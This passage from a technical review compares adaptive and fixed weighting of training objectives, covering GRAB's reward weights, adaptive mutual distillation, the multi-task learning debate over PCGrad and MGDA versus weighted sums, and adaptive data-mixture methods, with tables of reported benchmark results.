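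The sweep has no fixed run between 468 and 846 tokens, the range where GRAB landed. A team could cover that range by sending some prompts to the "1, 2, 1" model and the rest to the "1, 2, 4" model. At an average of 579 tokens, that mixture would have an accuracy of 39.0, 4.4 points less than GRAB. A fixed setting in between might do better than the mixture, but the sweep omits the obvious candidate, "1, 2, 2". The paper describes the four runs as varying only the ratio of length to task, but the "1, 1, 1" run also doubles the weight on format relative to the task.

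The multiplier run, which keeps the weights of 1 on format and 2 on the task and adjusts only the weight on length, partly fills the gap. Li and colleagues tuned its target so that it would finish at about GRAB's length. Because a multiplier works through a weighted sum, the result suggests that fixed weights giving a similar length would score near 40, about 3 points below GRAB. A multiplier might do better with other settings, though. Li and colleagues report only one step size, 0.01, at which an average length of 3,000 tokens against a target of 2,500 raises the multiplier by only 0.002 per step.

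A finer sweep of the length weight would therefore probably not match GRAB, but a different format weight might. GRAB's average weight on format, relative to the task, was lower than in any run in the sweep, and nobody trained a model with the weights fixed at GRAB's averages. If such a run matched GRAB, the benefit would come from the average weights and not from changing the weights between groups.

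On the other benchmarks, Li and colleagues compared GRAB with only two of the fixed settings. The table shows the better one. Each cell gives accuracy and then average tokens.

| Benchmark | Fixed 1, 2, 1 | Lagrange multiplier | GRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet-Captions (finding events) | 44.0 / 2,013 | 42.2 / 1,212 | **44.2** / 1,231 |
| VideoMME (general questions) | **68.0** / 4,310 | 65.7 / 3,806 | 67.7 / 3,736 |
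| MLVU (topics) | 86.1 / 5,310 | 86.1 / 4,489 | **86.9** / 4,536 |
| MLVU (first-person videos) | **67.2** / 5,310 | 64.4 / 4,489 | 66.4 / 4,536 |

The two event-finding benchmarks also have a looser and a stricter standard of overlap, which makes nine accuracy measures. GRAB beat the fixed weights on seven of them, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, and lost on the two shown in the table. It beat the multiplier on all nine. Overall, GRAB was about as accurate as the fixed weights and used 13 to 39% fewer tokens.

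This supports the claim that adaptive weights can remove the need to search for good fixed ones. It is weaker evidence about whole Pareto fronts, because GRAB produces one outcome and has no setting for choosing another. A designer limited to 500 tokens on Charades-TimeLens would have to use the fixed "1, 2, 4" run, despite its much lower accuracy.

### Two models that teach each other

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models*, swept fixed weights in a different kind of training. They fine-tuned two copies of a language model on mathematics, medicine and law. One copy saw the subjects in their natural proportions, and the other saw more of the rarer ones. After a while, each copy also learned from the other's predictions:

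$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\times(\text{error on the data}) + \alpha\times(\text{distance from the partner's predictions}).$$

The adaptive method keeps a separate $\alpha$ for each subject and direction of teaching. Every 1,000 steps, it runs three short trials, one with all these weights lowered, one with them unchanged and one with them raised. For each subject and direction, it adopts the change that gave the learning copy the best validation score, then resumes training from the point before the trials.

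Fixed weights worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$ when only the stronger copy on each subject acted as the teacher. The table compares this setting with the adaptive method on Llama-3.2-1B, using the average score across six benchmarks.

| Training data | Seeds | Best fixed weight | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | First seed | 24.38 | 25.03 |
| Natural proportions | Three seeds | 24.35 ± 0.18 | 24.60 ± 0.38 |
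| More of the rarer subjects | First seed | 24.51 | 24.54 |
| More of the rarer subjects | Three seeds | 24.45 ± 0.06 | 24.59 ± 0.10 |

With one seed, the adaptive method led by 0.65 points in one setting and 0.03 in the other. Adding two more seeds reduced the larger lead to about a quarter of a point, roughly the size of its standard error, and fixed weights won on one of the three seeds. The smaller lead grew to 0.14, and the adaptive method won on all three seeds. Both leads are small, and the 0.65-point lead with one seed was largely due to chance.

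The adaptive method has its own settings, which matter more than this. With four schedules for the size of the method's adjustments, the copy trained on natural proportions scored 23.64, 23.96, 24.89 and 25.03. The main experiments used the schedule that scored highest, and two of the others did worse than the best fixed weight. But the trials add only about 5% to training time, excluding validation, so one adaptive run takes much less compute than a sweep.

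The study also includes a control that the GRAB experiments lack. Li and colleagues took the adaptive run's final weights and held them fixed from the moment the copies began teaching each other. This run scored 23.41 and 22.01, well below the adaptive run's 25.03 and 24.54. The timing of the weight changes evidently mattered, but the final weights were also a poor choice of fixed weights, since a fixed weight of 0.2 did better.

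### The dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning argued over much the same question before language models were trained with several rewards. In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks, and its training loss is usually a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. From about 2018, many papers proposed methods, such as MGDA and PCGrad, that compute a gradient for each task and adjust how the gradients combine. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's. These papers generally reported better results than a plain sum.

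*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested several of these methods against a sum with all weights equal to 1. On three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, none consistently beat the sum when it was trained with ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. Kurin and colleagues suggest this is partly because many of the specialised methods also limit overfitting to some extent. The robot tasks used reinforcement learning, and earlier papers had reported an advantage for PCGrad on them, but it disappeared when the plain sum was given a larger memory of past steps and better reward normalisation. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while one with PCGrad or MGDA took more than a week.

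Xin and colleagues tuned the fixed weights instead of leaving them equal. They trained small models to translate English into two languages at once, using nine weightings and six learning rates, for a total of 54 models per Pareto front. For French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method lay on the front obtained with fixed weights. In most runs, the adaptive weights barely changed.

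On French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did worse. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that a model four times as deep, trained with a plain sum, ran at a similar speed and improved results for both languages.

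On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive, but most of Xin and colleagues' best models were trained with less than a fifth of the weight on one of the two tasks. Both groups attribute many of the reported gains to weak baselines. For instance, published error rates for MGDA on one set of face images range from 8.25% to 10.82%, a spread much larger than the disputed gains.

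In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) answered with a theoretical case against fixed weighted sums. They studied linear networks in which several tasks share a hidden layer too narrow to fit them all well. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces, and the most balanced outcomes can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, which no choice of weights can select.

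When the hidden layer has a single unit, weights can reach the whole front only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. This quickly becomes less likely as the number of tasks grows. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin tosses, half of all sets of three tasks would meet this condition, but only one in 64 sets of five would.

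Hu and colleagues then fitted 100,000 models, with random weights on the three objectives, to predict three of the torques in a robot arm. These models tended to predict only one or two of the torques well. MGDA found a balanced solution that none of the 100,000 had reached.

They say they don't aim to refute Xin and colleagues, whose networks were very different, and they call for a theory of why weighted sums do so well in practice. The valleys also appear only when the network is too narrow. With a wide enough layer, every task reaches its best result at once under any positive weights. Choosing at random between two networks also removes the valleys, for the same reason that a coin toss between two policies fills a dent in the Pareto front. A language model that samples its responses can already mix behaviours this way, so the argument applies to it only weakly.

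Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) partly combine the two sides in *AutoScale*. They start from the finding that well-chosen fixed weights can match the specialised methods, and observe that such weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size. They then use measurements such as this similarity to pick fixed weights without a full search.

### Mixing the training data of language models

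Language model developers face a related choice when they decide how much code, law or mathematics to train on. Drawing 30% of the examples from one source gives its loss an average weight of 0.3, so a mixture that changes during training is a set of adaptive weights. Experiments on these mixtures use prediction losses rather than rewards.

*Aioli* (Chen, 2024) reports that no existing method for choosing the mixture of training data, adaptive or otherwise, consistently beat stratified sampling, which draws from every group at a set rate. Some did up to 6.9 points worse on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The paper attributes this to inaccurate estimates of how the mixture affects the losses. Its own adaptive method, which keeps re-estimating those effects, beat stratified sampling on all six datasets, by 0.27 points on average.

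*DynamixSFT* (2025) reports larger gains for adaptive mixing of fine-tuning data, up to 5.3% over sampling in proportion to dataset size. It tested only one other fixed mixture, equal shares, which did consistently worse than proportional sampling. If two default mixtures differ that much, a tuned fixed mixture might well have beaten both.

In *DataFlex* (2026), adaptive mixing raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.79 points over natural proportions, but made its perplexity worse. The baseline scored 25.17% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, so perplexity is more informative here. DoReMi, which uses small models to choose a fixed mixture in advance, had the best perplexity.
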